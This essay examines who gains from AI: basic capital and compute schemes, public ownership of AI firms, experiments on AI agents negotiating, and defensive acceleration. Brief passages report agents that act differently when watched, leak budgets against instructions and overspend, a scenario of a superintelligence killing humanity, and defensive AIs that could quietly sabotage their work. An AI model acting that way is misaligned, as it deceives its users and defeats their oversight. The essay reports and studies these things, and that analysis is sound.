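Growiec and colleagues compare universal basic capital with taxes that pay for a basic income. In their model, capital ends up earning nearly all income, so its distribution determines how unequal incomes are. Suppose capital earns an average of $100,000 per person and a tenth of the population owns all of it, so each owner gets $1 million and everyone else gets nothing. If the government takes half of this income and pays it out equally, everyone gets $50,000, and each owner keeps $500,000 on top. Giving everyone an equal share of half the capital produces the same incomes.

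Either way, the variance of incomes, the model's measure of inequality, falls to a quarter of its original value, because it is proportional to (1 − τ)², where τ is the fraction of capital income that people share equally. The policies differ in who owns the machines. With the tax, the original owners keep all of them, so they have reason to hide income, move capital abroad and lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. Universal basic capital is the only policy Growiec and colleagues survey that changes ownership.

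This is an advantage, but the model is theoretical and doesn't include shareholder votes. It would show the same fall in inequality if every citizen's shares were non-voting. It therefore supports universal basic capital as a way to spread wealth, but doesn't show how much control people would gain.

Because AI software eventually earns almost nothing in the model, Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on tokens to do little about inequality in the long run, although it might help at first. By the same reasoning, shares in a developer that rents its chips could be a worse long-term investment than shares in the companies that own the chips. Sanders's fund would hold both kinds of shares, but the value of a 5% stake in OpenAI alone would depend on one developer.

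People outside the United States would get nothing from a purely American fund, however much AI they bought from American companies. One proposal in the survey would base a company's contribution on its sales within a country, so that the company couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters. Smaller countries could copy this, at the risk that some companies would stop selling there.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that governments cap the total number of AI chips and robots, auction tradable permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. Growiec and colleagues also examine this idea. It resembles a capital tax that funds a basic income, but is harder to evade because companies pay before they build. The scheme would give citizens no ownership stake, but it would let their governments decide how much compute there was, which might be more useful than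 shares if the main aim were to slow AI down.

### Public computers and cooperatives

Governments can also own the chips. The European Union and its partner countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Since 2024, EuroHPC has been setting up AI Factories, which offer European companies and researchers some of this capacity for AI. The US National AI Research Resource is meant to give researchers access to computing power and data through a single portal.

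Garrido-Merchán (2026) asks in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* how far such programmes are governed in common, drawing on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Ostrom won a Nobel Prize in economics for showing that communities can look after shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without selling them or handing them to the state. She identified eight features of arrangements that last, such as clear boundaries and cheap ways to settle disputes. The most relevant here is that most people affected by the rules can help change them.

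Neither public programme passes that test. Administrators of the American programme decide who is eligible and how much computing time each user gets, so Garrido-Merchán calls it a quasi-commons. EuroHPC does well on another of Ostrom's features, because national centres have their own responsibilities within a larger European body, but its users don't govern it either. These judgements are based on published documents, and users might have more informal influence than the documents show. Both programmes mainly serve researchers and businesses. The tenant could benefit indirectly if a legal charity used public compute to build a model for housing law, but she would have no say in how the compute is allocated.

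Garrido-Merchán also argues that sharing only one part of AI isn't enough. If researchers train a model on a public supercomputer and a company then keeps the model to itself, the public has paid for the compute but gained little control. An open scientific collaboration avoided this with BLOOM, a language model released in 2022. It trained the model on a French public supercomputer and also published the weights.

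Small cooperatives can give their users much more say. The Inference Cooperative, which provides AI models to its members, needs their approval for any change to its computing infrastructure, according to its document *Compute Working Group*. Any member can join the group that draws up proposals, and the group goes dormant if there is no consensus to adopt one. The members approved the group's remit only in November 2026, so there is little record of how well this works.

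A member of such a cooperative can help decide which machines run her agent, and perhaps avoid a host that would cut her off during a rent strike. She has no influence over what frontier developers build or what chips cost, and membership is not guaranteed. A government could combine the cooperative with universal basic compute by letting people spend their allowance at a provider they govern. They would then have both compute and a vote on how the provider runs it, although the government would still control the allowance.

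### When the state owns what it regulates

The most serious objection to public ownership is that it may concentrate power further. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the federal government can't be neutral towards AI companies it partly owns, because it also taxes them, buys from them and investigates them (quoted in Leddy's article). The Financial Times reported OpenAI's offer days after the federal government had delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model. Axios points out that a government with a stake would have a financial interest in such decisions.

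Sanders's bill raises the same worry on a larger scale. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* emphasises that the commission would exercise all the voting and governance rights attached to the public's shares. A president who already commands the army could nominate the people who vote half the stock in the companies that supply the army's AI. Senate confirmation is some protection, but much depends on whether the president can dismiss commissioners who disagree. Donald Trump dismissed members of several independent agencies in 2025. If Andersen and Ross are right that oil made countries less democratic only after governments took over the revenue, that is a reason to be careful about the bill.

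Sanders would reply that fewer than a dozen people now control the future of AI, and that voters can't remove any of them. That is a strong argument for change, but the change doesn't have to give one commission all the votes. In 1994 the economist John Roemer proposed giving citizens coupons that they could invest in competing mutual funds but couldn't exchange for cash. If ten such funds shared half the stock of an AI company, each would have 5% on average. The tenant could move her coupons to a fund that opposed selling landlords better agents than tenants could get. No fund could dictate to the company, and no minister could direct all the funds at once. The funds would have to cooperate to win a close vote, which is a real drawback, but it seems worth accepting.

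DeHaven also objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the state already owned, whereas Sanders would take stock from private investors. Sanders answers in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public has a claim to the wealth it generates. This gives some support to a public share but doesn't explain why it should be half. The commitment problem also applies to investors, who might doubt the government's promise that a one-time tax would stay one-time.

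Public ownership does not guarantee the dividend either. Alaska's fund pays every resident roughly $1,000 a year, according to Prospect. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could vote against the politicians responsible, but they had no individual shares in the fund to rely on instead.

### Can public systems keep up?

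Public supercomputers have far less computing capacity than the leading AI companies. JUPITER, a EuroHPC supercomputer that opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 class. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had about 70 times as much capacity at the end of that year, so a public body that tried to train a frontier model on JUPITER would be at a large disadvantage.

A public provider can still be useful without training the best model. It can run open-weight models that others have trained, and spend its money on privacy, reliable service and help for people who struggle with technology. This may be enough for a tenant who needs to compare rents. It would also give her an alternative if a private supplier dropped her, which could make private suppliers treat people better, including those who never use the public service.

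A public service that relies on open-weight models depends on companies continuing to release them. It also can't give the public a say over systems that developers keep to themselves. Share ownership could do that, at least in principle, and so could regulation. Public provision therefore seems better suited to protecting people's access to AI than to giving them control over frontier systems.

### Do company proposals serve the company?

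OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says that "a broad distribution of power" will help lead to a better future. Critics doubt that the company's policy proposals would achieve this. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports the charge that the proposals are a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A company that expects stricter rules has a reason to prefer a public fund, since a government and millions of citizens would then profit when the company did. OpenAI may also have more immediate reasons. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* notes that the company was preparing to list its shares while its infrastructure costs were rising.

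Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* compares OpenAI's 2026 paper with the company's record in California. In 2024 OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a state bill that included independent audits, incident reporting and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups. The governor vetoed the bill. The 2026 paper recommends audits, incident reporting and wider access to AI. The article allows that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state regulating AI.

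Gardels accepts that big technology companies will probably put their own interests first, but he thinks OpenAI's paper deserves attention because elected politicians have offered so little. That seems fair, since a self-interested proposal can still be good and the public can ask for better terms. For a stake in OpenAI, these could include full voting rights, a ban on the government promising to side with management, and a public vote on who manages the shares. If OpenAI offered only a dividend while it lobbied against regulation, citizens would get some money and a reason to oppose regulating the company.

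## Whether a weaker agent can get fair terms from a stronger one

The tenant's agent, whoever owns the company behind it, will sometimes have to negotiate rent with a landlord's agent that may run on a better model. Economists have a standard theory for bargaining when one side is better at it, and since 2025 several research groups have tested the question by having AI agents negotiate with each other. A reasonable benchmark for fair terms is the deal two equally good agents would have reached in the same situation. This is a modest standard because the situation itself may be unfair to the tenant.

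### Skill and alternatives

Suppose a second-hand bicycle is worth $10 to its owner and $30 to a buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they have a gain of $20 to divide. The mathematician John Nash argued in 1950 that reasonable bargainers would choose the price that makes the product of their two gains as large as possible, which here is $20. A generalised version of his solution allows one side to bargain better than the other. It maximises

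(*p* − *c* − *s*)^*a* × (*v* − *p* − *b*)^(1 − *a*)

where *p* is the price, *c* the seller's cost and *v* the value to the buyer. The outside options *s* and *b* are what the seller and the buyer would each gain without a deal, and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, is the seller's bargaining weight. The solution is

*p* = *c* + *s* + *a*(*v* − *c* − *s* − *b*).

In words, each side first gets as much as it would have had without a deal, and the seller then takes a share *a* of whatever gain is left. For the bicycle this gives:

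| Seller's weight | Seller's outside option | Buyer's outside option | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0 | $0 | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| 0.7 | $0 | $0 | $24.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.7 | $0 | $8 | $18.40 | $11.60 |
| 0.7 | $8 | $8 | $20.80 | $9.20 |

The buyer pays $4 more when the seller's agent is stronger than hers. But if she could get an identical bicycle elsewhere for $22, which makes her outside option worth $8, she pays less than she would if the agents were equally good and she had no alternative. So alternatives can matter more than skill. They also matter more against a stronger agent. Each dollar of outside option lowers the price by 70 cents when *a* is 0.7, but by only 50 cents when the agents are equal.

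The last row shows that the seller can have alternatives too. A landlord with a queue of applicants has a good outside option, and a better agent for the tenant does not shorten the queue. Business schools call this outside option the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. *PieArena* (2026), a test of AI models in realistic negotiations, counts a deal as possible only if it beats every party's best alternative.

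The formula can exaggerate what an alternative is worth. The economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky explained in 1986 that it fits best when *b* is what the buyer gets while the talks drag on, or if they suddenly collapse. If she has to walk away to get it, the seller only needs to match it. The alternative would then lower the price of the bicycle from $24 to $22, rather than to the formula's $18.40. If the seller's agent were only as good as hers, she would pay $20 anyway, so the alternative would make no difference. The tenant would have to walk away to take a flat nearby. A right to stay at the old rent until a tribunal decides is worth more to her, because she benefits from it throughout the dispute.

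The formula also assumes that both sides know each other's costs and values, agree at once and keep to the deal. Laura Mack's extension from her landlord's AI agent would count as a success by this formula, although she lost her home. The formula also represents everything that makes an agent good at bargaining as *a*, and does not specify how much a better AI model raises it.

### Anthropic's office market

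The most realistic test so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents traded employees' real belongings, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. In December 2025 the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging system, and nobody could step in. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

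Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants filled in a survey before learning which market was real and that some agents had used a weaker model.

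People with Opus agents made about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same items across markets, Opus agents sold for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of a typical price. One buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, people gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could be due to chance. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model was which, 17 of them ranked what they ended up with under Opus higher, and 11 ranked their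 Haiku result higher.

With 28 people in the survey, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference. People can also be happy with a deal that could have been better. Somebody who sells an old bike for $38 has no reason to feel cheated unless she hears about the $65. The fairness ratings do show that people's own judgement of a deal is a poor way to tell whether they had a weak agent.

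Telling an agent to be tough didn't help. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the effect was not significant once Anthropic allowed for this. Buyers who asked for the same tactics paid no less than others. If that holds more widely, the tenant can't make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain hard.

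The participants were volunteers from one AI company, selling mostly unwanted belongings to colleagues they would see again. Both sides' agents came from the same developer, and nothing as important as housing was at stake. The price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's advantage if it was better at finding promising trades. A market that included companies would be less friendly, and the gap could be wider there.

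A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had agents trade books for employees in six offices, then repeated every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But the markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent was right 61% of the time about which of two books its user would prefer, compared with 50% for random guessing. Negotiating skill is of little use when an agent pursues something its user doesn't want, so a public scheme might do well to spend some of its money on helping agents find out what people want.

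### What a weaker model costs

Simulations allow higher stakes and many more repetitions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate over real electronic goods, vehicles and properties. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with buyers' budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

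To measure how much money a weak agent loses its user, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, as the strong agent and three older or smaller models as the weak ones. They compared the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more than when both sides used DeepSeek-R1. Sellers with a weak agent received 9.5% less on average and 14% less in the worst case.

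Throughout the experiment, the choice of agent mattered more for sellers than for buyers. When GPT-3.5 was selling, the best and worst buyer's agents got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart, but when GPT-3.5 was buying, the choice of seller's agent changed the discount by 14.9 points. The bargaining formula doesn't predict this difference, which may have to do with the seller's extra information. If it holds in real markets, a better agent would help a freelance translator more in negotiating her fee than in negotiating her rent, and companies would gain more than their customers from upgrading their agents.

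A 2% surcharge adds only $30 a month to a rent of $1,500, but the weakest agents also made mistakes that could ruin someone. GPT-3.5 exceeded its user's budget in about 6% of cases, and the smallest Qwen model in the tournament, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, did so in about 12%, compared with fewer than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5 and the Qwen model overspent more often when the budget was low. Some buyers' agents told the seller their budget early on, against instructions, and ended up paying more than the retail price.

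Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models in 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a retailer over how much to order and what to pay. Only the retailer knew whether demand was high or low. Neither side had an outside option, which makes the study a fairly clean test of skill. In part of it, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced the same company's smaller GPT-5-mini. The buyer's share of the total gain was as follows:

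| | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Seller uses GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 37.9% |

Because the outside options are zero, the seller's share can be read as the weight *a* in the formula. A GPT-5.2 seller facing a GPT-5-mini buyer had an *a* of about 0.65, so the 0.7 in the bicycle example is plausible.

The table also shows how upgrades can cancel out. If both sides start with the small model and the seller upgrades, the buyer loses 6.7 points. If she then upgrades too, she recovers only 2.7 of them, so she is worse off than when both had the small model. These results come from one pair of models from one developer, and OpenAI's models tended to favour sellers in this study, so the exact numbers won't carry over. But if a government improves everyone's guaranteed agent, companies could well upgrade theirs too, leaving rents almost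 unchanged.

Across developers, general ability was a poor guide to which model got the better deal. Alibaba's most capable model in the test, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the best models from Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) found something similar among six models available in late 2025. GPT-4.1 mini got the lowest payoffs in their buying and selling game, although it scores close to the full GPT-4.1 on general reasoning tests. Anyone certifying that a guaranteed agent is "of sufficient quality" would have to test how it bargains, and probably retest each new version.

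Liang and Xu also found that patience mattered more than the choice of model. They told both agents how much value a deal lost for each side with every round of talks. In the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini pairings, the buyer's share was about 67% when the seller was in more of a hurry and about 26% when the buyer was, a range of about 40 points, compared with 17 for the choice of model. A tenant who must find somewhere to live by the end of the month is in a hurry, and the landlord usually isn't. Enough savings to pay for two months in a cheap room might improve her terms more than a better model would, which is a point in favour of cash.

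The agents divided the gain more evenly than theory predicts. In the condition that most favoured the seller, perfectly rational bargainers would have left the buyer about 13%, but buyers' agents got 40%. Today's models seem to tend somewhat toward splitting the difference, which protects the weaker side. This may not last, because a large company can train or instruct its agents to hold out for more, and expert instructions may achieve more than the casual ones used in Anthropic's office. Liang and Xu cite a competition in which agents written by 286 entrants held more than 180,000 negotiations, and the strategy in the agents' instructions was a main factor in the results.

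### Using information and alternatives

A landlord's agent will often know when a tenant's lease ends, how often she has paid late and which school her children attend. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing about the other side helps a negotiator, using a car sale in which agents negotiated ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some runs, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

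Knowing the other side's priorities did not reliably help an agent. On a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is a perfect deal, a seller that knew the buyer's priorities scored 0.044 lower than an uninformed seller, and the buyer it faced scored 0.069 higher. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but the seller clearly did not gain. A buyer that knew the seller's priorities scored only 0.016 higher than an uninformed buyer.

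The agents had understood the lists. Their written reasoning usually identified early on what the other side cared about, but they then tended to concede it without asking for anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents state a concession and a matching demand before every offer, but the deals became no more efficient.

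This is good news for the tenant for now, but nothing in the study suggests that the weakness is permanent. The main experiment used Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, and a second model of about the same age gave similar results. The researchers work for Salesforce, which sells software to sales departments and presumably wants agents that can use what they know about customers to get better terms.

The dependence on opening prices is easier to act on. Ríos and colleagues found it in stronger models too. When Gemini 2.5 Pro bargained with itself, the opening offer and the final price had a correlation of 0.91. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, varied the seller's first price for a camera. When the seller opened at $520 instead of $550, three Gemini models bought the camera for $5 to $15 less. Two of the three did even better when they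 made the first offer. In practice the landlord names the rent first, but the tenant's agent could at least reply with a figure based on comparable flats instead of a percentage off the landlord's figure.

Outside options also help only if the agent uses them. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared how four small OpenAI models and people negotiated the sale of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. The researchers then gave the models six scenarios that varied the strength of each side's alternatives and the time available. When GPT-4o-mini played both sides with full details of the house, the median price was $225,000 in all six, so sellers with an excellent alternative typically got no more than desperate ones.

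If the tenant's agent behaved like that, a new right to go to a tribunal would have no effect on her rent until she went to one. These were small models that nobody would choose for the job today, but a government on a tight budget would buy cheap models. A guaranteed agent should have to show that it gets better terms for people who have an alternative than for people who don't.

Many people have no good alternative to the deal they are offered. Oh and colleagues tested five models as buyers in several kinds of market, including one with a single seller. They scored each deal on how much the buyer saved, how far she moved the price, and whether she got what she wanted. They report that monopoly left buyers worse off with every model. Their figures support this when several products were on sale, where all five models scored lower and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by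 about 9 percentage points. With a single product, four models scored lower and GPT-4o-mini's score stayed the same. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but a more capable agent still couldn't create a second seller, and the result is what the formula predicts when *b* falls towards zero.

### Companies' agents and consumers' agents

In most of these experiments, the two sides are alike except for the strength of their agents. Real companies have other advantages over their customers. They can reply in milliseconds and talk to thousands of people at once, and they know more about what they sell.

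Speed is a large advantage. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' assistants dealt with the agents of businesses such as building contractors. The assistants overwhelmingly took the first proposal they received, which gave whoever answered first a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, which spread its choices most, took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13%.

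An agent that accepts the first offer gives up its user's outside options. A customer may have five willing contractors, but her assistant bargains as if there were only one. Requiring the agent to wait for several offers seems like an easy fix, at least when the user has time to wait. Until agents do this, businesses have more reason to respond quickly than to offer low prices or good work.

Some sellers know better than the buyer what she needs. A garage, for example, can replace a part that was fine or charge for a repair it never made. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) put AI agents on both sides of markets like this. At the initial prices, almost no buyer's agent was willing to deal with the sellers. When the same agents met repeatedly, competition pushed prices down, and nearly all buyers took part from the fourth round on. Total welfare rose substantially,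 but the sellers gained at the buyers' expense.

The experts cheated less when consumers' agents could recognise them from earlier rounds, although a good deal of dishonesty remained. This gives some support to Krier's hope that reputation systems will keep agents honest. When the experts' agents pursued total welfare, they never cheated, and consumers always came to them. The tenant has no say in the goals of her landlord's agent, but a regulator might.

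### Will better models close the gap?

A hopeful reading is that the differences will shrink as the technology matures. Once every agent is good enough, an even better one will add little, much as a faster calculator doesn't give a more accurate answer. A gloomier reading is that the stronger side will keep taking a little more from every deal without the weaker side finding out.

The evidence for convergence is strongest on mistakes. In the study by Liang and Xu, the oldest and weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the best models never did. Most of these contracts came from two models that didn't reason step by step before answering. The middle group also captured 96% of the available joint gain, compared with 99% for the best models. A public agent of middling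 quality can therefore already avoid almost all money-losing contracts, and a simple program that blocks any rent above the tenant's limit would protect her further.

Some agents still get a larger share of the gain than others. GPT-5-mini, which belongs to that middle group, got worse terms than GPT-5.2 whether it was buying or selling. Ríos and colleagues looked for convergence among the models of late 2025 and didn't find it. The models behaved in consistently different ways, and some regularly got more than others. Zhu and colleagues compared six sizes of the same Qwen model and found that larger ones got better prices in both roles. None of these studies used the leading models of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

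The two kinds of result should differ, because an agent that gets the arithmetic right can tell whether a contract loses money, and a stronger agent can't do better than that. A share of the gain depends on relative skill. One side's share can rise only if the other's falls, so no level of bargaining skill makes a tenant safe from a landlord who has more. The gap might shrink in practice if the best move becomes obvious to every decent agent, as it is in noughts and crosses, but negotiating a lease with forty pages of terms seems much more complicated.

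Almost all the direct evidence that people don't notice when they get a worse deal comes from *Project Deal*, because simulations have no users to ask. It is one small survey, but I expect the result to hold elsewhere because people see only the deal they got, not the better one they missed. A more capable model would not change that. Checking on the agent occasionally is not enough either. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) describes misaligned behaviour in negotiating agents and finds that their conduct changes depending on whether the user is present.

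A regulator or consumer group could notice the gap on people's behalf. Anthropic found it by running the same market with different models. A regulator could similarly have every agent on sale negotiate the same thousand leases, then publish the rents. A tenant would then know that her agent tends to pay, say, 3% more than the best one, and could decide whether that bothers her. Even small losses are worth measuring, because paying 2% too much for everything has about the same effect as having a 2% lower income.

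*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses certifying agents as another remedy, so that each deals only with others of similar ability. That could work for selling a bike, where one buyer is as good as another. But the tenant has to negotiate with the company that owns her flat, so matching would help her only if the law made the company use an agent no better than hers. Companies would have a strong incentive to cheat, and inspectors would need to know which model a company was actually using.

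### A weak agent or none

The comparison so far has been between a weak agent and a strong one, but many people today have nobody to bargain for them.

Suppose the bicycle's owner asks for $28 and the buyer, who hates haggling, would simply pay it. A weak agent that gets the price down to $24 saves her $4, and an agent as good as the owner's would save her another $4. If she would otherwise have gone without a bicycle, the weak agent gets her one worth $30 to her for $24, a gain of $6, and the better agent still adds only $4. Having any agent at all therefore accounts for a larger share of the benefit when the person would have done worse on her own.

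*Project Deal* could not measure the size of this benefit because it had no group of people who traded for themselves. But few employees would have asked 68 colleagues whether they wanted a broken folding bike, so even those with Haiku probably made sales they would otherwise have missed. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

A bad agent can also be worse than none. In the house sale that Shah and colleagues studied, sellers represented by GPT-4.1-mini got a median of $225,000, the least they would accept, when the buyer used the same model. People who sold for themselves got $230,000. Without the agent, sellers would have gained $5,000 at the buyers' expense. The shopping agents that exceeded their users' budgets also made a mistake that people rarely make when they shop for themselves, because people rarely forget how much money they have.

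People may also be less helpless against a company's agent than one might fear. Liang and Xu cite an experiment by Chen and Huang in which human retailers bargained with AI suppliers, and the results resembled bargaining between people in many respects. But the participants had been asked to bargain and had nothing else to do. The tenant would be bargaining after a day of looking for work and might agree to the increase just to be done with it, whereas her own agent, like the company's, would not get tired.

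Companies will also change their prices once many customers have agents. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with an AI shopping agent to one without. If the agent makes sellers on a platform cut all their prices, no consumer is worse off. But in some conditions one product's price falls while another's rises, and some people who keep buying the second product end up worse off than before anyone had an agent. Similarly, a landlord who expects every applicant's agent to ask for 5% off can add 5% to the advertised rent, so only people without an agent pay it in full. That would be a reason to guarantee everyone an agent, though mostly to keep them from falling behind.

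If the landlord won't negotiate, the tenant's agent can still check four hundred listings overnight and find her a cheaper flat if there is one.

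## Whether a good-enough AI protects its user

An agent searching four hundred rental listings overnight only has to search well, even if the landlord's agents are more capable. If most of what people need for their own protection is like this, a modest guaranteed agent could keep them fairly safe from opponents with far better systems. But if most of it is like bargaining over the rent, where a stronger model could get better terms, they would stay exposed even if the government kept upgrading the agent.

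### Reaching a level or beating an opponent

In a threshold task, success depends on reaching a certain level, regardless of the opponent's resources. In most English tenancies, for example, a landlord may not ask for more than five weeks' rent as a deposit. An agent that can apply this rule will detect a clause demanding eight weeks, even if the best model in the world drafted the lease. Similarly, once an update has closed a flaw in the tenant's phone, an attacker can't get in through that flaw, even with a million chips.

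In a contest, success depends on how much each side has relative to the other. Economists often use a formula that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. If one side has resources *x* and the other has *y*, then

chance that the first side wins = *x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*)

The exponent *r* measures how much extra resources still help. If *r* is 1, doubling your resources doubles your odds of winning. If *r* is close to zero, extra resources hardly matter and each side wins about half the time. Suppose the landlord has 100 times the tenant's resources and *r* is 0.3. Since 100^0.3 is about 4, her chance is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Other values give very different results:

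| *r* | Her chance if he has 100 times as much | Her chance if he has 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 44% |

The right-hand column also shows what she would gain if the government made her allowance ten times larger. At *r* = 1, her chance would rise ninefold but still be poor. At *r* = 0.1, it is already decent and would barely change. But somebody with no resources loses at every *r*. This is an exaggeration, because people can argue for themselves, but it fits the tenant who never files a claim. A mediocre agent would help her most where *r* is low.

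Threshold tasks are harder than they look for two reasons. The opponent may be able to raise the threshold, for instance by replacing the unlawful deposit with a "furniture fee" that only a specialist would recognise. Also, an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. An agent that gets each task right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a hundred tasks without a mistake.

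Optimists and sceptics about a guaranteed agent mostly disagree about which real conflicts resemble which case. Nobody has measured *r* for most of these conflicts, though some of the evidence below gives a rough idea of its value.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made perhaps the best case that widely held tools can hold off a stronger actor. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) summarises his programme, which he calls defensive acceleration, as speeding up technologies that make society more resilient to physical and informational threats. He prefers this to slowing AI down across the board.

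*My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies the idea to a hostile superintelligent AI. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, such an AI releases engineered viruses in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they were. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put air filters in our buildings.

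Buterin uses a pandemic to illustrate how partial defences combine. He estimates that better air might cut transmission fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and even crude immune boosters by a factor of 1.5, which together make an eighteenfold cut. One person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in an unprotected population, so that reduction would stop even measles from spreading. He admits that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance of partial failure might deter it from attacking.

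He thinks cybersecurity will eventually favour the defender strongly, because a developer with a very good bug-finder can run it before releasing the software. To protect people against manipulation, he wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and is explicitly loyal to them. A superhuman persuader would then face a person helped by an AI only slightly less capable than the persuader. He hopes to keep the formula's ratio of resources close to one, so that *r* matters less.

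However, he writes that defence becomes unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the worst case as one where an actor makes a sudden leap and then finds every further improvement first. So even the leading advocate of defensive tools doesn't think a cheap agent protects its user no matter how strong the opponent is.

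Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that the condition would hold. He expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, and he thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much to overcome. Somebody has to supply the analyser on the tenant's phone, and in his scenario the only developers close to the frontier have untrustworthy AIs themselves. He also points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everybody body armour wouldn't be feasible.

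In the same discussion, the commenter abramdemski noted that the defensive technology would come from the AIs it was supposed to stop, which could quietly do the work badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Tom Davidson sided with Buterin on timing, arguing that factories and robots take years to build, so a defender six months behind might still be fine.

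I think the best of these replies concern supply. A personal defender can work only if someone other than the attacker builds it, it is nearly good enough, and it arrives in time. Those conditions look hard to meet against a superintelligence that controls its own industry. They are easier to meet against a landlord or an insurance company, which doesn't make the models and can't stop other people from buying them.

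### Who finds a flaw and who has to fix it

Buterin's prediction is easiest to check in cybersecurity, because AI has already become very good at finding software flaws. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider take over a server.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, when nobody knew how to exploit it. Every possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the small security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't settle on one. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". The security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported how serious the flaw was on August 11, 2026, and the fix came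 out 71 days later.

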